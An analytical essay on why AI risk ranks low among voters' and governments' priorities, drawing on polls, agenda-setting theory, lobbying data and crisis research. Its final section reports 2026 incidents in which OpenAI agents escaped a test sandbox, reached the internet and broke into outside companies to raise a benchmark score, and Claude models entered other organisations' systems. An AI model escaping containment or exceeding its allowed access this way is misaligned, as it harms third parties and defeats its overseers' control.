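Health care also ranks low when voters have to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 69% called it important, but only 13% made it their first or second choice in the Echelon Insights poll, and 2% named it in the Economist/YouGov poll, which allowed only one answer. American politicians don't ignore health care, so a low score on a single-answer question doesn't prove that an issue has no political weight. But support for AI as a priority drops more than support for health care when voters have to choose. If the AP-NORC and Echelon Insights polls are comparable, about one in five of those who called health care important would put it in their top two, compared with about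 one in nine for AI.

Questions about worry have the opposite bias. Asking whether AI could threaten human survival raises the idea with people who may not have thought about it that week, and they can say yes without giving up anything else. The question about safety standards did include a drawback, slower development, but most people would not expect it to affect them.

Congressional staff seem to think AI is a low priority for voters, which matches the stricter polls. In a survey of senior staff reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' three most important issues, and 6% expected AI or data centres to be. A member of Congress who relied on these aides would know that voters want AI regulated but would still see little electoral danger in delaying regulation for another year.

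Britain shows a similar pattern, although the evidence is older. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 72% of people in the United Kingdom would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% in their previous survey. But when the pollster Ipsos asked Britons in August 2025 to name the most important issues facing the country, about half mentioned immigration and about a third the economy, and AI was not among the leading answers. The Ipsos poll was taken before the Iran war and in a country with a different party system, so AI's low ranking is not just a result of American politics in 2026.

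### Does worry run out?

One explanation is that people can worry about only so much at once. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer found that people would rather suffer two large losses on different days than on the same day. They suggested that everyone has a limited store of emotional resources for coping with losses, which takes time to refill. In 2006 Elke Weber, who studies how people judge climate risk, developed this into the "finite pool of worry", the idea that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Part of her evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics when a forecast made them worry more about the weather, even though the political risks had not changed.

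If people have a finite pool of worry, the war and high prices could be using up worry that would otherwise go to AI. Researchers could test this idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a new danger suddenly frightened almost everyone. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues separated worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). Attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but people who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about climate change too.

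American polls from 2026 are also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed pool of worry. According to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026), inflation had been the leading issue for four years and reached its greatest importance yet in October. Concern about AI had surged only a month earlier, when a fixed pool would have led it to drop. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. These polls aren't a controlled test, since worry about AI might have grown even faster in a year with fewer other worries.

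AI can rank low even if worry about other issues doesn't reduce worry about AI, because a ranking depends only on which issues worry voters more. Suppose a voter's concern is 9 out of 10 for living costs, 8 for health care and 7 for AI. This voter will tell a pollster that AI is worrying and that the government should regulate it, but will name living costs as the most important problem. They will still name living costs if their concern about AI rises to 8.5.

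Sisco and colleagues' distinction therefore fits the polls better than Weber's original idea. If attention is limited rather than worry, campaigners can interest people in AI without first making them less worried about prices, but they need an occasion when AI doesn't have to compete with prices for attention.

### Is AI too distant?

Psychologists call how remote something feels its "psychological distance". According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, an event can be remote because it is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or may never happen, and people think about remote events more abstractly. A loss of control over AI is remote in at least two of these ways, since it lies in the future and may not happen, while a supermarket bill is remote in none of them.

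Some of the polling fits this account, as most people seem to expect the job losses to fall on others. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while Saad reports that 27% feared for their own jobs. The first question was about AI over ten years and the second was about technology in general, but the 52-point gap is probably too large for the wording to explain.

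Distance explains less about how voters rank issues. The fighting in Iran is thousands of miles from American voters, yet 64% of them called it important. Few issues are more abstract than the state of democracy, but about three in ten voters on election day said it was the most important issue facing the country, second only to the economy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Not everyone sees AI as remote, either, since 53% told Quinnipiac University Poll that it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

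Research on climate change gives another reason for doubt. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), a review by Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute, found that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them. Experiments that made it feel closer did not reliably make people more willing to act. Telling voters that dangerous AI is only a few years away might not make them much more willing to act either.

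Voters can already feel the effects of the war, unlike those of a possible AI disaster. Peoples and Sanders quote a Republican voter who blamed the war for rising prices. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war.

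### Does AI lack a victim?

People may also care less about AI risk because they can't picture anyone it has hurt. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and asked how much they would donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one girl, with her name and photograph, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations to $1.43.

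Later research found a much smaller effect. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of many such experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between having an identifiable victim and helping. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

AI has had identifiable victims too, and they may help bills pass without being necessary. Parents in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children and have told their stories to Congress. One of these parents campaigned for a law on "companion" chatbots that California passed in October 2025. But two weeks earlier, the state had passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, even though its campaigners could not point to a victim.

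Inflation is the strongest counterexample to the idea that an issue needs a well-known victim to become a priority. It has no such victim, yet voters put it first. It stands out because nearly all of them have paid more for something in the past week.

### No party to vote for

A voter who cares about AI also needs a candidate who would act on it. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked adults which party they trusted to handle each of thirteen issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, while 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any issue. By comparison, 29% trusted neither party on the economy and 24% trusted neither on immigration. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

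Someone who trusts neither party on AI has no reason to let the issue decide their vote, however worried they are. Health care may be different, because more voters trusted the Democrats than the Republicans on it, by 44% to 21%. The broad agreement that AI needs rules could also be part of the problem, because a candidate gains little by promising rules that the opponent's supporters also want, unless the opponent refuses to promise them.

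Corruption is evidence against this explanation, because it ranks high among voters' concerns even though many trust neither party to reduce it. In the same poll, 41% trusted neither party on corruption, nearly as many as for AI. Yet 14% of voters told Echelon Insights that political corruption was the biggest issue facing the country, second only to the cost of living. Parties could also be saying little about AI because so few voters put it first, rather than the other way around.

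### Data centres on the ballot

Voters did act on one part of the subject, the data centres where AI companies train and run their systems. These are warehouses full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often water. PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes angry public meetings from Minnesota to New Jersey, where residents complained about noise, falling property values and the use of local energy and water.

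On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents mention air pollution and utility bills.

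In a Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 21% said they would support one. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In a Gallup survey of registered voters, 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest in the same survey.

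A data centre can become a salient issue more easily than a loss of control over AI, because residents know where it will be, who wants to build it and what it may do to their bills. They can also stop it on their own. In Olson's terms, a town of a few thousand people is a small group that can keep the benefit of stopping it to itself.

The form of the vote probably mattered as well. Someone choosing a member of Congress has to weigh AI against prices, health care and the war. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so a voter who ranks data centres tenth can still vote against one without giving up anything on the other nine. We can't tell from the November results how much this mattered compared with local costs. A vote on independent safety tests might also have passed easily, given the 86% support for them in the Quinnipiac poll.

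Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project is already unpopular, so the industry's defeats in these towns don't prove that it would lose everywhere. People fight warehouses, airports and power lines near their homes too, and many would probably have opposed an equally large and loud building that had nothing to do with AI.

The votes also do little to reduce the risks that worry AI researchers most. A company that loses a vote in one county can build its data center in the next, and the systems it trains there will be no safer. Opposition could slow AI development if it spread widely enough to make computing power scarce, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike. Campaigners for AI safety may still benefit, since people who come to a meeting about a data center's water use may stay to hear about other harms.

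### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the focus on extinction have often said that, if attention is limited, warnings about a future catastrophe might draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

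In three preregistered online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom read randomly assigned news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, and others emphasised its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various harms.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. All groups worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Sisco and colleagues similarly found that worry about one danger need not replace worry about another. The results also fit the Quinnipiac poll, in which 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

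Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's stated concern, but weaker evidence of how years of coverage affect it. Participants could also say they were very concerned about everything, as in an ordinary poll. Hoes and Gilardi did not make them choose which harm a government should deal with first, though one danger would be most likely to crowd out another when people have to make that choice.

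The critics worry mostly about people with more influence than the average reader of headlines. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, mass copying of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in *Nature*, similarly argued that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation, at the expense of people who study or suffer the present harms.

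Part of the complaint is about funding. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, was paying for a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these advisers could draw lawmakers' attention towards catastrophic risks and away from discrimination or copyright. A congressional committee has time for a limited number of hearings, so it is harder for its members to respond to two dangers at once than for a survey participant to worry about both.

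Surveys of the public can't test whether warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. A proper test would follow hearings, bills and grants over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Erich Grunewald tried a rough version in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), using policy decisions, internet searches, the social media followings of prominent critics and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. None showed a clear decline after extinction became a common topic in 2023. But the essay covers less than a year, and present harms might have received even more attention if extinction had not been in the news.

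When a foundation with a fixed budget for AI spends more on research into loss of control, less is left for groups that work on discrimination. Those groups lose nothing if the money comes from a donor who would otherwise have spent it on pandemics. Much of the money for research on AI catastrophe has come from donors in the effective altruism movement, who had rarely funded work on algorithmic bias, so direct losses were probably small. Politicians' time is harder to expand, although California's legislators passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risks in the same session.

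## How do governments choose which risks to act on?

In 2023 and 2024, members of the US Congress introduced more than 15,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. A bill needs staff to draft it, a committee to examine it and time for debate, all of which are scarce. Government departments can handle thousands of matters at once because they divide the work among specialists, but a cabinet or legislature makes its biggest decisions more or less one at a time. A government's agenda, the set of problems it is actively working on, is therefore much shorter than the list of problems it knows about.

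Voters' priorities influence the agenda but leave officials a lot of choice. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) compared how the American public and federal policymakers discussed AI over time. Policymakers' attention to AI generally followed public discussion of its economic side, but not of its ethical side.

### Problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects reach the agenda by talking to people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

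- Problems are conditions that people think the government should do something about. Officials notice them through statistics, complaints and disasters.
- Policies are the proposals that specialists develop, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The survivors tend to be practical, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- Politics includes the public mood, elections, changes of personnel and pressure from organised groups.

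A subject has its best chance when all three come together, which Kingdon called a "policy window". Windows usually open because of an event or a change of government, and they soon close. Advocates therefore keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem worries officials at the time.

Whether a government acts on a risk can depend heavily on what the proposed law would require, as California's response to catastrophic AI risks shows. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In 2025 the bill's sponsor returned with a lighter version that mainly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The danger was much the same, but this version was easier to accept, and Newsom signed it.

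If Kingdon is right, governments will act first on AI harms that have a workable remedy. Loss of control is at a disadvantage because no official statistic tracks it and no remedy is known to work. Schiff used Kingdon's framework in *Looking through a policy window* to study 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government collected between 2016 and 2020. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) used it in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* to argue that the release of ChatGPT helped large technology companies gain more power over policy. A policy window can therefore help the companies as well as the people who want to regulate them.

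The framework is more useful for explaining laws after they pass than for predicting them. Once a government has acted, analysts can easily identify a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment, but foreseeing when the three will coincide is much harder.

### Long neglect, then a burst

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner asked how the same shortage of attention affects the size of policy changes. If governments adjusted their spending in response to many small, independent pieces of news, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they examined inflation-adjusted yearly changes in dozens of categories of US federal spending since the 1940s. They found far more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would produce. With colleagues, they later found the same pattern in several other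 democracies.

They attributed it to friction. Changing a policy takes effort and agreement, so officials put it off until the pressure is strong. Suppose the evidence of a danger grows by one unit a year, and a government reconsiders its policy only when the policy is six units behind. It does nothing for five years and then makes six years' worth of changes at once. If alarm makes it go three units too far, it won't reconsider the policy for another nine years.

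Wars and financial crises could produce the same pattern of delays and bursts even if institutions didn't slow decisions down, since a sudden large problem calls for a sudden large response. Jones and Baumgartner therefore compared different stages of policymaking, which all face the same events. Changes were more extreme in budgets, which need many people's agreement, than in the subjects of congressional hearings, which a committee can change easily. This suggests that institutions add to the delays and bursts, though it doesn't show how much of any one burst they cause.

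Their account predicts that evidence about AI will accumulate for years with little effect, followed by a rush of laws that may go too far or address the wrong thing. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that American states had passed one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. This could be such a rush, or the states may have been keeping up with AI, which also changed enormously in those years. Long neglect would do more damage with AI than with most problems if the danger became irreversible before the rush of laws came.

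### Getting onto Britain's list

Some governments also rank dangers formally. Britain does this in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Older instructions for preparing the assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), allowed officials to include a risk only if it could credibly occur within two years. This generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, evidence that somebody had the intention and ability to carry it out. Officials could also leave out a risk if there was too little evidence to assess it.

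The time limit has since changed. A House of Lords committee recommended a longer one in December 2021, as CSER reported. The assessment completed in 2022 looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for malicious acts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same periods. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the minimum likelihood still applies, but they also give the old two-year limit, so their description may be out of date.

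A minimum of 1 in 100,000 would not exclude an AI catastrophe if officials accepted the experts' figures. Spread evenly over the years, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is about 1 in 1,500 a year, more than sixty times the minimum. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% by 2100, from the institute's earlier experiment, is also above the minimum, at about 1 in 64,000 a year. But sceptics would probably put most of that risk late in the century, so their figure for next year could be below the minimum. The rule about insufficient evidence is a more likely obstacle, because nobody can calculate these odds from past cases.

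AI is missing from the register because the UK government classifies it as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage gradually. The register covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks separately. Gradual job losses from AI fit the chronic category, but an AI system that escaped from its developer's computers would need an emergency response within hours.

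In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next public risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. The British government is therefore aware of the danger, but the businesses and voluntary groups that use the public register to plan for emergencies learn about AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for instance by speeding up cyberattacks.

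Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what a government would need to be able to do, instead of how likely each danger is. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone had the legal power to shut the computers down. Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is. The researchers tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, and at most two people rated each one, so their rankings are only illustrative.

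### Paying for a danger that may not come

Governments do not always act on the risks they list. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* points out that Britain was unprepared for COVID-19 even though it had ranked a pandemic among its gravest risks for over a decade. The committee blamed this partly on incentives. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, told it that any one major danger is unlikely to strike during a government's term, so no government has much reason to prepare. For example, a danger with a 1% chance of striking each year has about a 5% chance of striking during a five-year parliament, so about 19 in 20 governments that paid to prepare for it would see no benefit during that term.

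Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that a new minister for emergencies would never be senior enough to make the prime minister and the Treasury spend money on "something that is not happening". The committee wanted a spending target for resilience and an independent office to check how well prepared the government was. It cited research finding that measures to reduce disaster risk save, on average, about four times what they cost.

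The committee also criticised discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. At the Treasury's usual rate of 3.5% a year, £100 of benefit in twenty years counts as about £50 today. Discounting matters less for AI if the danger is close, since £100 in five years still counts as about £84. The political problem is just as serious over five years as over twenty, because voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster.

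Regulators face almost the opposite incentive. Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that people blame regulators for harm they fail to stop but not for benefits they prevent. An agency with clear responsibility for AI accidents might therefore be very cautious, even while the ministers who fund it have little interest in the subject.

### Why African governments put development first

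Governments with less money can act on fewer risks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI issued by ten African countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. There were too few documents for a statistical analysis of the text, so they read each one and judged how strongly it emphasised development and safety.

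All fourteen strategies strongly emphasize development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco but low in those of six other countries, including Egypt and Senegal. Leaders' speeches could differ from official strategy, as in Ethiopia, where safety was fairly prominent in the strategy but not in the speeches.

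The documents that discussed safety dealt mostly with disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and contained little about the concentration of power or the risks of more capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments largely overlook AI safety, but their own ratings support the narrower claim that several governments take present harms seriously while almost none say much about longer-term dangers.

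There is a good case for this ordering. A government that cannot supply reliable electricity or basic health care can save lives with money it would otherwise spend on an uncertain danger. African governments also have little influence over that danger, since Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models. Many of them could reasonably think they would lose by paying for AI safety even if every other country paid too.

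Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already affecting Africa, so safety is not a luxury that can wait. They also argue that technology companies help make safety look like an obstacle to growth. Their first point is convincing for present harms, but African governments already discuss those the most. It is less convincing for loss of control, which an African government could do little to prevent by itself.

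Taking part in international rule-making is cheaper, and the researchers make a stronger case for it. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Rules and tests designed elsewhere may not suit African languages or infrastructure, and they become harder to change once other countries have adopted them. Sending a few officials to these discussions would take very little from a health budget, though it would take some time from people with scarce technical skills.

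### What American state committees leave out

Much richer governments leave out the same dangers, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports between 2020 and 2025. They compared the risks in these reports with those in 65 research documents from the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks.

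| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

If the committees had mentioned AI pursuing its own goals as often as the researchers did, the odds of all 18 leaving it out would have been less than 1 in 100,000. But Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is tilted towards researchers mentioning more risks. The database consists of documents written to classify AI risks, and people cataloguing risks will include dangers that a committee with a practical task would leave out. The figures also show only whether a document mentioned a risk, not how seriously the committee or researchers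 took it.

The committees' tasks explain part of the gap. Of the 18 committees, 15 gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, 11 gave economic growth and 10 gave better government services. A state deciding whether to use a chatbot in its benefits office needs to know whether the chatbot will treat applicants fairly. It has less reason to ask whether a future system might escape human control, which many state officials would consider a federal matter.

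The committees' advisers may also have influenced which risks were listed. Of the 35 outside participants New Jersey's report drew on, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry participants weren't necessarily the reason loss of control was left off the list, since some AI companies discuss that danger more openly than most state officials do. But across the 18 reports, the committees discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks.

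A committee's report also does not reliably predict what a state will do later. California's 2023 report was one of the 18 that left out AI pursuing its own goals, yet two years later the state passed its law on catastrophic risks. Wiener, who sponsored the law in the state senate, could put the subject on the agenda without the committee.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), an international report written mainly by researchers in China, puts the risks in a similar order. It gives priority to misuse, false information and failures of critical systems because these already cause harm, and describes catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping the means to shut systems down, so giving a risk low priority need not rule out acting on it.

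### Two European decisions

In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The dates come from the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

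| | Nudification apps | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date before the amendment | No specific ban | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Starting date now | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Typical victim | Somebody who finds a fake nude image of themselves | Somebody who is refused a job and may never learn why |
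| Who bears the cost | Makers of the apps, and image tools that must block such requests | Companies and public bodies in many industries |

Tangible harm seems to explain the difference. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children. Britain also acted on this kind of harm with its 2025 plan to criminalise the use of AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, which is listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

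But high-risk systems have had visible victims too. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a campaign against benefit fraud that wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The EU still postponed the original date for systems like that one, which suggests that tangible harm is not enough to keep rules on schedule.

Cost to industry distinguishes the two decisions better. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Hardly any established company wanted to defend nudification apps. The Commission's own explanation for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, whereas companies can stop offering nudification apps without such standards.

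A third set of rules helps to test these explanations. The Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. These duties cover loss of control, which has no identifiable victims, and they apply to some of the world's richest companies. Explanations based on tangible harm or corporate lobbying would both predict a delay. But the duties affect only a few developers, and the EU had published a code of practice that showed how to meet them.

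The three decisions fit Kingdon's account fairly well, because the EU went ahead where it had a workable rule and few companies had to change what they did. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions. Governments might also have wanted the delay for economic reasons and used the missing standards as an excuse.

### Lobbying and election money

Companies have much more money for lobbying than AI safety groups do. OpenSecrets, which compiles American lobbying disclosures, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all subjects, including social media and privacy.

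The digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to a 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. That total is a third higher than in 2023 and covers all digital policy, not just AI.

The records sometimes show what a company asked for. In 2023 *Time* published a document in which OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act did not classify them that way. OpenAI may have influenced the decision, but France and Germany also wanted lighter rules for such systems, partly to protect their own AI companies.

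Supporters of the AI industry began spending on elections on a large scale in August 2025, when they launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates friendly to the industry.

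Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started a rival group called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026, so company money funds both sides of the argument. Safety groups also lobby directly. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, co-sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

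The side with more money does not reliably win. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 to 1. Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most of the issues nothing changed, largely because officials were attending to other issues. That helps whichever side prefers the existing rules. Companies that want to avoid new federal duties need only keep Congress occupied with other subjects, but those that want Congress to override state laws have to get AI onto its agenda.

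## Do alarming events lead to lasting action?

A government that has neglected a danger for years can start work on it within days of a frightening event. Whether that work continues depends partly on how long the public stays interested. The economist Anthony Downs tried to explain how long such interest lasts in 1972, soon after Americans had become alarmed about pollution.

### How attention rises and falls

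Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about many domestic problems goes through five stages, which he called the "issue-attention cycle":

1. Pre-problem: experts are alarmed but the public takes little notice, even though conditions may already be at their worst.
2. Alarmed discovery and enthusiasm: a dramatic event frightens people, and they expect society to solve the problem quickly.
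3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would take a lot of money and that many of them would have to give something up.
4. Gradual decline: some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer problem takes over the headlines.
5. Post-problem: the subject gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the alarm produced usually survive.

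Downs expected this pattern for problems that most people do not suffer from, whose causes also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that stop being exciting. Loss of control over AI meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third, because AI companies keep releasing more capable systems that can cause new incidents.

The political scientists B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity in government peaked at or just after the height of public concern. *Resources*, the magazine of an American environmental research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems but still supported environmental protection. A fall in attention therefore need not undo what governments did during the alarm. Critics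 of Downs add that new institutions can keep the public aware of a problem, and that attention to one issue can raise or lower attention to another.

### The argument that AI needs a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that governments may make rapid progress on international AI rules only after a crisis. They don't want a crisis, but they think better summits can't break the present deadlock.

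According to the paper, the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. Other countries want access to AI more than they want to regulate it. International bodies can't enforce rules, and companies far outspend regulators. The paper compares an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion set aside for enforcing and implementing the EU's AI Act. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is.

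A crisis could change this by making inaction more costly than cooperation and by giving a few officials the authority to act quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues examine three earlier crises:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to respond, and they understood how the damage was spreading. Governments went on to create the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks, though poorer countries had little say in them.
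- WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain strengthened its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible.
- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count but produced little lasting international machinery. Governments argued about where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

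The deadliest of these crises therefore produced some of the weakest reforms. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting change if the harm is obvious and affects all the major powers equally, and if the field already has trusted experts and working institutions.

They drew these conditions from the same three cases, so the cases can't also test them. The financial crisis also affected countries less equally than they suggest, since China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009 while the American economy shrank. And they didn't count the crises that changed nothing, so they can't show how often crises lead to reform. But their paper came out in March 2026, before a run of alarming events that provides a small independent test.

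### From break-ins to a White House accord

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI, supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its AI agents hacked outside companies during a test |
| Late July | 1,134 AI insiders ask the US government to help create ways to slow AI down |
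| Late July to early September | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar incidents |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| Mid-September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown, and Trump rejects it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 December | The companies agree to deadlines |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems from test environments.

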